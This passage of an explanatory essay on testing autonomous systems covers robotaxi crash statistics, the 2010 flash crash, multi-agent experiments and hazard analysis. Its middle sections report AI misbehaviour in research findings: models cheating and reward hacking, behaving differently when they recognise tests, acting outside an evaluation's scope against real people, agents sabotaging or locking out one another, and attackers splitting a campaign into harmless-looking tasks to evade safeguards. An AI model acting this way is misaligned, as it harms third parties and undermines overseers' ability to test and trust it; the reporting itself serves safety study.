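Luck can't plausibly explain these differences. The count of three is small enough that the underlying average could be as high as 8.8, but even that would be 85 per cent below the human figure. Many crashes by human drivers go unreported to police, and Waymo adjusted for this only in the injury comparison, so the other two rows may understate its advantage.

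The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has made its own comparison of robotaxi and human crash rates. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that robotaxi companies have had to report even minor scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore counted only the robotaxi crashes that a person would normally report to the police. They found 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to Safe Home Alabama (2026). Streetsblog USA (2026) reports a reduction of 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and 81 per cent for injury crashes overall.

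The human drivers in these comparisons include people who are drunk, tired or in old cars, so the results show an improvement on current traffic. A careful driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that partly addresses this by comparing its robotaxis with cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. The robotaxis had 90 per cent fewer injury claims.

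Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, and acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles for one. The figure of 275 million miles also assumes a perfect record, which the fleet does not have. Humanoid Liability, a website about legal claims involving robots, describes a crash in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding Tesla hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man. The Waymo was waiting at a red light, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include the crash.

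At the 2013 national rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have about one chance in five of recording no more than one death over that distance, which would be the record here if the San Francisco death were the only one. With one death, the minimum distance rises to about 435 million miles. The national rate is only a rough guide for city streets, but a better benchmark would not solve the problem of having so few deaths to count. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports another death, in Dallas in August, after the period these figures cover.

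Results for single cities also need careful interpretation. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, because it had none in either. Human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance in Los Angeles, so zero is strong evidence there. In Atlanta, where Waymo had driven only 8.6 million miles, human drivers would have had about two. The upper limit for Atlanta under the 3/*n* rule is 0.35 serious crashes per million miles, well above the human rate of 0.22.

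The crash figures also leave out some kinds of harm. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an outside review of 78 crash reports, includes a case in which an SUV tried to pass a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways and any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo. It also doesn't count delays to ambulances caused by stationary robotaxis, as in the San Francisco power cut, because these aren't crashes. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete.

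### Assumptions that fail in practice

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble future use. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five areas without much snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars travel only on roads the company has already mapped. A low crash rate there is weak evidence about freeways or winter roads. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes a recall in June 2026 after several Waymo cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles by then.

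Simulated trials can also miss problems. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for catching space debris that appeared to meet its requirements in simulation, until tests on a physical model exposed the limits of the hardware.

The trials must also be independent, and a fleet's miles are not independent when one event, such as a power cut, affects all the cars. To assess how the fleet copes with city-wide emergencies, we have to count emergencies rather than miles, and there have been very few. Even if a fleet had come through ten without trouble, we could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of trouble in the next was below 26 per cent.

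Finally, the system must stay the same. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, because dividing them would leave too few for each. If the company replaced its software every month and counted only the new version's miles, it would have about 17 million for each version. A month without a death would then show only that the death rate was less than 16 times the national average. Starting the count from zero each time is too strict, since most of the software carries over from one version to the next. The pooled record is probably best read as evidence about Waymo's process for developing and checking software, which has produced a series of versions with low crash rates. This makes another good version likely but doesn't guarantee it.

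A repair can make a system worse. Most reliability growth models assume that repairs work, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad one can introduce a new fault, with no limit on the harm. Only another long run without failures would rule this out. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing. In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, according to The Machine Record. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the date on which Waymo said every car had the new software. This suggests that the correction was incomplete. It does not show that the correction made matters worse, because the fleet was also driving more miles by then.

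## What learned components add to the difficulty

A programmer who repairs written code can point to the lines that changed. The behaviour of a learned component such as a neural network comes from numbers called weights, and a large network has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the network's outputs fit the training data. Researchers can so far read only fragments of the resulting rules, which makes a network harder to test than written code, even before it becomes part of a larger system.

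### How testing a network differs from testing code

Testers check hand-written code by comparing its output with a specification. For a payroll program, the tax rules define the correct deduction. Nobody can write an equivalent rule for which patterns of pixels are pedestrians, so developers use a neural network to recognize them. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out that safety requirements are about objects, distances and time, not pixels.

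Without a specification, developers train and test a model against examples or a stand-in for what they want, and the stand-in can be wrong. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model that helped decide which American patients received extra care. Its developers measured how ill patients were by the cost of their past care. Because of inequalities in American health care, less is spent on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. It could still have scored well on a test that compared its predictions with actual costs.

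Small changes to a network's input can also produce very different outputs. This happens in written code too, but a programmer can often find the branch where the outcome changes and test both sides. A network has no marked branches to look for. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, a task that offered an easy way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 7 per cent when peralice kept the task the same but added one sentence to the start of the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that measures agent behaviour. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative.

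Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it processes in use. Suppose a camera system misses 1 per cent of pedestrians in clear weather and 20 per cent in fog. If 2 per cent of the test images show fog, it misses about 1.4 per cent overall. In a city where 30 per cent of images show fog, it would miss 6.7 per cent. This is a mild case, because the testers measured the system in fog and can correct for the new mixture. If the training and test data contained no fog, the testers would not know how the system performs in it. Many networks also produce an answer for an unfamiliar scene just as they do for a familiar one. Zheng and colleagues recommend that components report "unknown" when conditions fall outside their assumptions, but someone must first work out what those assumptions are.

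Outputs can also vary between runs. A language model normally picks each word by a weighted random draw. An AI agent is a model that takes a series of actions by itself with tools or other software, so one early difference can change every later step. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one cybersecurity evaluation 43 times on Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of those runs the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a tester would have a 79 per cent chance of seeing no such actions in a single run, and a 31 per cent chance of seeing none in five runs.

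All these problems recur when a model is retrained. A programmer who changes one module can retest that module and whatever depends on it, but the same weights in a network contribute to many behaviours, so training that improves one can alter others. A misbehaviour that OpenAI's researchers had not seen before appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call it "calculator hacking" and class it as reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the developers did not intend. Known behaviours can also change. The sentence that sharply cut Fable 5.2's cheating had made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

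### Why results for the parts do not add up

In a self-driving car, information passes from sensors to a perception network, then to a description of the scene, a planner and finally the brakes and steering. Zheng and colleagues note that some of it can get lost or distorted at each step. Suppose the perception network rates an object as 60 per cent likely to be a pedestrian and 40 per cent likely to be a sign. If it passes on only the word "pedestrian", the planner will treat that classification as certain, even though both parts may have done well in their own tests.

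Kroll and colleagues make the same point about benchmark scores for fairness, safety or alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend). They consider these scores necessary but not enough to show that a whole system is safe. Their aviation example involves no learned component. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX airliner had already performed well in a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots. Fatal accidents followed, and regulators grounded the fleet for more than a year.

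A language model may pass its tests when run by itself and later work as an agent with access to email, web pages, a company's files and notes from earlier sessions. Some of what it reads then, such as new emails, did not exist when it was tested. Any mistake the agent saves in its notes also becomes part of its input in later sessions, but most tests start with an empty memory.

Williams and colleagues measured how much the environment can affect the same model's behavior. They had a new model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations, then used the results to forecast how often it would misbehave after release. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They then reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release, which removed any difference in what users were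 asking. Most of the largest errors remained, so the main cause was the difference between the test environment and the real one, including the state of the tools. The shift in users' conversations mattered much less. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

### Models that recognise tests

A test predicts how a component will behave in use only if the component behaves the same way in both settings. Hand-written code can behave differently when tested if someone programs it to, but language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and they distinguish the ability to recognise a test from the tendency to act differently because of it.

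Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected records of 413 test sessions and 333 real ones and asked 12 models which were which. Each model's score was how often it rated a random test session as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each commercial family the newest model did best. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that models from China can recognise tests too.

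These models were answering a direct question. Other researchers look for models that suggest in their written reasoning, without being asked, that they may be being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the testing organisation Apollo Research, put the rate at 1 to 2 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6 per cent for some experimental models. Li and colleagues cite another Apollo figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to a third of runs in one set of tests, so the rate evidently depends a good deal on the test.

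UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, by late 2026, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases in some tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did. The company says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

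The 96 per cent figure counts cases in which a model considered that it might be in a test, which is weaker than believing it. If a model suspected a test just as often during real tasks, it would not be distinguishing tests from real tasks. The rate has also not risen steadily. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found voiced awareness of being tested in 16 per cent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43 per cent in a version of GPT-5.5. But a model can recognise a test without writing about it, so a lower rate of voiced awareness may not mean less awareness.

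Whether test awareness changes a model's behaviour matters most for prediction. In a 2025 experiment summarised in *AI safety at the frontier*, researchers altered the written reasoning of OpenAI models. Removing signs of test awareness raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting them lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Tests of those models would therefore have made them look better behaved than they were.

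Other studies found smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which voiced awareness had only a limited effect on behaviour. OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) even found a difference in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, all six models they compared did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and incorrect statements of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. This may explain why peralice's added sentence, which mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, had such a large effect.

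A model's awareness of being tested can make it look either safer or less safe than it is, so testers need to measure the effect for each model. They could allow for it with a margin only if the error always made models look safer. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often voiced this awareness that the results would be unreliable.

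### When a test does harm

AI agents have left test environments and reached outside systems in four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and in the AISI evaluation of Mythos 5. A test can therefore also be a deployment, sometimes with fewer safeguards than a normal one. Cybersecurity evaluations commonly run without the safeguards used on released models because testers want to measure the model's full capabilities.

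Such incidents are rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them from training and from tests in other fields, and found no further cases as serious as the four. More testing gives better statistical evidence but also more chances of an accident. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

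A model can also mistake reality for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated recreation of the AISI evaluation. The researchers found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people its actions would affect were simulated. This does not fully explain its behaviour, because it also often went ahead in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that real people would be harmed. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated.

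### Looking inside the model and making tests more realistic

Interpretability research, the study of a network's internal workings, offers one way to narrow the gap between tests and use. Researchers can train a probe, a simple formula that reads one fact from the network's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes probes that could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models examined, scoring above 0.7 where guessing would score 0.5. A probe can therefore detect awareness that the model never states. Anthropic uses related methods and, according to cheema, found internal signs that test awareness had shaped a choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models.

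Researchers can also strengthen or suppress these internal signals, and Li and colleagues cite several studies in which this changed a model's safety-related behaviour. Testers can therefore estimate what a model would do if it did not recognise the test. The estimate is imperfect because suppressing one signal may disturb others, and because the altered model is not the one customers will use.

The other approach is to make tests so realistic that models have little by which to recognise them. Williams and colleagues did this by reusing real conversations, about 1.3 million of them, to test four OpenAI releases. In the simulated sessions, models showed about as much awareness of being tested as in real use, and far less than in traditional tests. The method also correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases where the rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by at least half between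 models. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in seven, hardly better than chance.

Predicting the size of a rate was harder. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real figure, but some missed by more, including one by a factor of 21. For GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming that each misbehaviour would stay as common as in the previous model, partly because many rates had hardly changed. The main study left out business customers, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's coding agent. Simulating the tools that agents use gave promising results, which suggests that the largest source of error is at least partly an engineering problem.

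The method can find only behaviour common enough to appear in the sample. The researchers set the limit for detecting a new misbehaviour at about three cases per 100,000 replies. If a service sends 100 million replies a day, one a tenth as common would still occur about 300 times a day. Some researchers try to forecast such rare behaviour from small samples, and others try to prove that a network cannot produce it.

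## When many autonomous systems act on one another

Waymo could change its cars' software after the San Francisco power cut, and AWS could switch off its Planner and Enactors, because each company controlled the parts that had caused the problem. When systems from different organisations interact, no single organisation controls them all. Each can test its own system, but nobody tests the combination, and there may be no complete list of the systems involved.

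### Feedback between separate owners

Suppose two online shops sell the same book and set their prices automatically. One shop's program sets its price 1 per cent below the other's, to be the cheapest. The other program sets its price 20 per cent above its rival's, because its owner relies on a better reputation. Each time both programs update, the price rises by a factor of 0.99 × 1.2 = 1.188, so after 20 rounds a £20 book costs about £627. Neither owner would find the problem by testing a program against a fixed price. The result depends on the product of the two factors, and each owner knows only one of them.

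Competitors usually want to keep their rules secret, since a shop that knows its rival's rule can exploit it. They also change their rules in response to each other, so a test of last month's combination may no longer apply. Faster updates also leave people less time to notice a problem. If the programs update once a day, someone will probably notice the price within a week or two, but if they update every second, the 20 rounds take 20 seconds.

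### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent in four and a half minutes, then recovered most of the loss within about 15 minutes. No economic news explained the fall. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated. Their findings, in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, begin with one large sale.

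Investors were already nervous about Europe's economy, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program to sell the contracts, with a target rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

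The first buyers included high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long, and arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. The arbitrageurs bought the cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall in prices from the futures market to the stock market.

The fast traders soon wanted to sell what they had bought, but there were few other buyers, so they sold mostly to each other. According to the regulators, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. These resales counted as trading volume, and the fund company's program set its selling rate by volume. If traders double the volume by passing the same contracts around, a program that aims for 9 per cent of volume will sell twice as fast, even though no new buyer has appeared.

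By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. Some individual shares kept falling, because so few buyers remained that automatic sell orders went through at almost any price. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent and rose back to $39.51 in four minutes. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

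### The dispute over its causes

The day after the regulators published their findings, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". In April 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working from London, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", which means placing orders one intends to cancel to give other traders a false impression of supply or demand (FIA, 2015). Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud (Morris, 2016), but the plea did not settle whether the false orders caused the crash. *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) still reported only that the trades "may have contributed".

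Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined E-mini orders millisecond by millisecond and thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the fall. His false orders were priced far from the market, and such orders had little or no relation to later price movements. In their simulation, a large, poorly executed sale in an unsettled market was enough to produce a crash, which supports the regulators' account. They could not rule out that a trading program had reacted to Sarao's orders, because analysts have no access to the specifications of the programs trading that day.

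The fast traders may not have done anything unusual. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, used confidential records that identify each account and found that the relation between price changes and high-frequency traders' purchases was the same during the crash as on the three days before. The relation did change among slower market makers, who also make a living by buying from sellers and selling to buyers. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far fewer than the 75,000 for sale. Studying the fast traders earlier that week would have shown how they would behave in a crash, but not that a crash was coming.

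The role of the links between markets is also disputed. The regulators describe arbitrageurs spreading the fall, but Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a third paper called *The Flash Crash*, present evidence that a breakdown of arbitrage made the market fragile, because the seller then depended on buyers in one market. In INSEAD Knowledge, a business school magazine, they add that the first shares to crash were those whose prices had first stopped matching across exchanges. The two accounts could both be right if arbitrage spread the fall at first and then broke down.

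Even the recovery has two explanations. The usual one is the five-second pause. The other comes from Aldrich and colleagues, who noticed that reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later, so traders were seeing old prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the rules required the reports to be labeled as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. They call this finding preliminary.

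AWS's engineers could read the code of both Enactors and say exactly what had happened. Researchers studying the 2010 crash have a nearly complete record of what the programs did, but they don't have the programs themselves and can't rerun that day's trading.

### Teams of AI agents with a shared goal

A team of AI agents has its own kinds of failure even when one organisation runs it and all the agents have the same goal, which should be an easier case. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) treats agents under a single governance separately in its report on multi-agent risks. Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records of agent teams at work and sorted the failures into 14 types, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in a smaller set of just over 200 records, about 42 per cent of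 the failures came from the specification of the task or the team, 37 per cent from the agents' dealings with one another, and 21 per cent from poor checking of results. These percentages do not show whether one agent would have done better alone. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that clearer roles and better coordination did not solve the problem by themselves.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same task either to one agent or to a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.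 These goals conflict because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covers treatment for only 14.

The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Anthropic models. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than 5 for the two weakest. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from how the model performs alone or how the same team performs on another task.

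Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the social-psychology term for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. A coder with one module to write tended to leave the rest alone, as its instructions normally require. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing sick patients, and to try to repair it when they noticed. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. On the news task, the link was clear for only one model.

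Most of the obvious remedies were unreliable. Having agents review each other's code did not close the gap, even in versions where they were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety did not close the gap on the sepsis task either. A group chat helped somewhat with the newer models. The best remedy was to make one coder responsible for overall safety, with authority to change any file, and to have the project manager write safety requirements for everyone. The requirements did not make the agents test more, but they seem to have made their decisions more cautious. Even with both measures, part of the gap remained for one model on the news task.

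The researchers chose both tasks because earlier work had found a gap on them, so the results cannot show how common such gaps are. The single agent is also a demanding standard, because there are no other agents whose work it might wrongly disturb.

### Agents that serve different people

Agents can also share a resource while working for different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this in 77 simulated scenarios with up to five models from three companies. They compared a single agent that served every user, called a coordinator, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The results below are for Claude Opus 5, in teams whose agents could message each other.

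| What the users share | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 64% of the best possible value | 30% | A team lead with orders to rank jobs by value |
| Queue for adding code before a release | 92% of the best possible value | 81% | Knowing the release manager's priorities |
| A clinic's full calendar | 84.3% of urgent cases handled properly | 70.5% | Stricter booking instructions |
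| Group food order or travel booking | Met one user's special request about twice as often as the team | – | A block on ordering until the agent has read its messages |

Larger teams shared the computing budget especially badly. As the number of agents rose from four to sixteen, the share that took any action fell from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66 to 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Agents running on OpenAI's models and the Chinese model Qwen also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without the agreement of those users' agents, about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually achieved more in total, so a good group score can hide behaviour that the users would object to.

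More communication did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams handled 81 per cent of cases properly without direct messages and 69.5 per cent with them. Agents without direct messages could still read and write shared patient notes.

In the group orders, the request had nearly always been sent to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before receiving it. AWS's slow Enactor similarly acted on an out-of-date check. Blocking the order until the agent had read every waiting message rescued 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed runs, while simply rerunning them rescued 46 per cent. Letting only a team lead place the order rescued 47 per cent, hardly more than rerunning, although a team lead helped greatly with the computing budget. The right remedy depends on how a team fails, so a designer still has to foresee the failure to choose one.

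A coordinator is not always realistic, because people with competing interests may not agree to share an agent. Separate agents can also do better than a coordinator. With stricter instructions, the Opus 5 teams in the clinic reached 95.3 per cent.

Agents with incompatible instructions can do active harm. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies treated each other's changes as deliberate obstruction and responded with sabotage, such as locking the others out of their accounts. In most runs with two older models, one copy won by force or the conflict never ended. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce, though in some, one copy had first locked out the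 others. In a separate experiment, agents competing for a shared queue sent it 2.4 million job requests in one run, and the system accepted 117.

### What the experiments can predict

Anthropic expects the behavior of deployed agents to vary more than that of the agents in its experiments, because deployed agents will have different histories and will often run on different models. That variation might prevent some of the overcrowding that occurs when identical copies make the same choice. It might also make truces harder, since an agent probably finds a copy of its own model easier to understand than a different model.

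Tests of this kind are also small compared with real use. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) warns that its experiments do not cover the full range of real environments. Cost is one obstacle to larger tests, since a single pass through 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios with an Opus 5 team takes about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 went wrong mainly because the test environment differed from the real one, and a simulated clinic or company differs from a real one in many more ways. The experiments are good evidence that these failures can happen, but their failure rates are only a weak guide to how often they will happen in real use.

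Anderson discusses three real incidents involving groups of agents in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated through a message board they had set up. In the UK AISI evaluation of Mythos 5, agents from separate runs used public code repositories to work together. A hacking group got an espionage campaign past Claude's safeguards by dividing it into harmless-looking tasks for several Claude agents.

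It is still unclear how much the agents in the Hugging Face attack influenced one another's behaviour. Some agents gave their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue, but Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for these tests, and outside investigations were still under way when Anderson wrote in August 2026.

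In two of the three incidents, agents cooperated when their developers wanted them to work separately. Most of the experiments found the opposite problem, with agents neglecting a shared task or getting in each other's way. Such failures may also be common in real use but go unnoticed by the public, because news outlets don't report problems as minor as a spoiled group order.

### Rival autonomous weapons

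Armed forces have even stronger reasons than shops or traders to keep their programs secret, and hostile countries will not test their weapons together. Scharre compares the danger with the 2010 crash because autonomous weapons on opposing sides could react to each other and escalate a crisis before anyone had decided to.

The arithmetic of the two bookshops applies here too. Suppose two countries have systems that answer each hostile move with one of their own, and one country sets its system to respond at 0.9 times the strength of the move. In tests against a copy of itself, each exchange (one response from each side) shrinks the confrontation to 0.81 of its previous size, so it soon fades. But if the rival's system responds at 1.3 times the strength, each exchange multiplies the confrontation by 1.17, and after ten exchanges it is nearly five times as large. The two governments have time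 to talk if an exchange takes a day, but not if it takes a second, because the tenth would be over before an officer had finished reading about the first. A false alarm, such as the missile track that misled the Patriot crew, could start such an escalation.

War also has no authority that can pause both sides at once, the way the Chicago exchange could pause E-mini trading for everyone. A country that stops its own weapons during the fighting takes the risk that the other side will keep firing. Nobody can cancel a missile strike either, whereas American exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

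Real weapons differ from this simple model in ways that could make them safer. They run out of ammunition, many defensive systems fire only at incoming threats, and a government can require a person to approve any attack. The evidence for runaway escalation is also indirect, since it comes from markets and from experiments such as Anthropic's. Anthropic's agents could make peace partly because they could leave messages for each other on a shared machine. Rival weapons may have no such channel, and each side would have reason to suspect that any message was a trick.

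Escalation may be a more immediate concern in computer networks, where AI agents have already carried out attacks. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that interactions between agents create dependencies that people find hard to understand, making it harder to predict how a cyber-incident might spread or escalate.

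## Hazard analysis: reasoning back from the harm

Engineers who cannot test every case can instead list the harms they want to avoid and work backward to how the system could cause them. Safety engineers call this hazard analysis. It makes the problem smaller because many combinations of events lead to the same few harms.

### Fault trees and failure mode analysis

A fault tree starts with one unwanted event and branches down into its possible causes. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, according to *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015). An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient alone, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. The analyst keeps dividing causes until only basic events remain, then looks for the smallest sets of these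 that would produce the unwanted event.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an airliner with a system to remove smoke if a lithium-ion battery malfunctioned. In a simple fault tree, smoke fills the cabin only if a battery malfunctions and the smoke removal fails. The battery's manufacturer expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours. If the smoke removal failed independently one time in a thousand (an invented figure), smoke would fill the cabin once in 10 billion hours. But the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the smoke removal, so the smoke removal gave no protection. The manufacturer's estimate was also wrong, since two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. An analyst can include such a dependency in a fault tree, but only if they know about it.

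Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. For each part, the analyst lists the ways it could fail and traces the effect of each failure on the whole system. Many analysts also score each failure for severity, likelihood and ease of detection, then multiply the scores to decide which failures to deal with first.

Both methods look mainly for broken parts. Leveson attributes this to the idea that an accident is a chain of events, nearly always component failures, human errors or releases of energy. The handbook adds that the older methods assume each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole system. These assumptions worked well for electromechanical equipment, but methods that rely on them can miss accidents in which nothing breaks. In one of the handbook's examples, a car rental company in Washington State had installed an anti-theft device that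 disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the ferry's motion set off the devices, and the cars could not leave the ferry until tow trucks arrived. An analyst who asked only how the device might fail would not have found this problem, because the device worked as designed.

### Losses, hazards and the control diagram

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find unsafe interactions as well as failures. In STPA, safety is a problem of control, and a system stays safe as long as a person, a program or a rule keeps it within certain limits. The handbook divides the method into four steps. A robotaxi fleet whose cars may request confirmation from remote staff, like Waymo's during the San Francisco power cut, can illustrate them.

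Analysts first list the losses, which can be anything the people affected would find unacceptable. For the fleet, one loss is death or injury, including harm to a patient whose ambulance arrives late. Another is stranded passengers.

They then list the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside it are bad enough. At a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, but the direction of the wind is not, because the engineers cannot control it. Two hazards are enough for this example:

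- A car moves into the path of another road user (collision).
- Stationary cars block a road that emergency vehicles need (obstruction).

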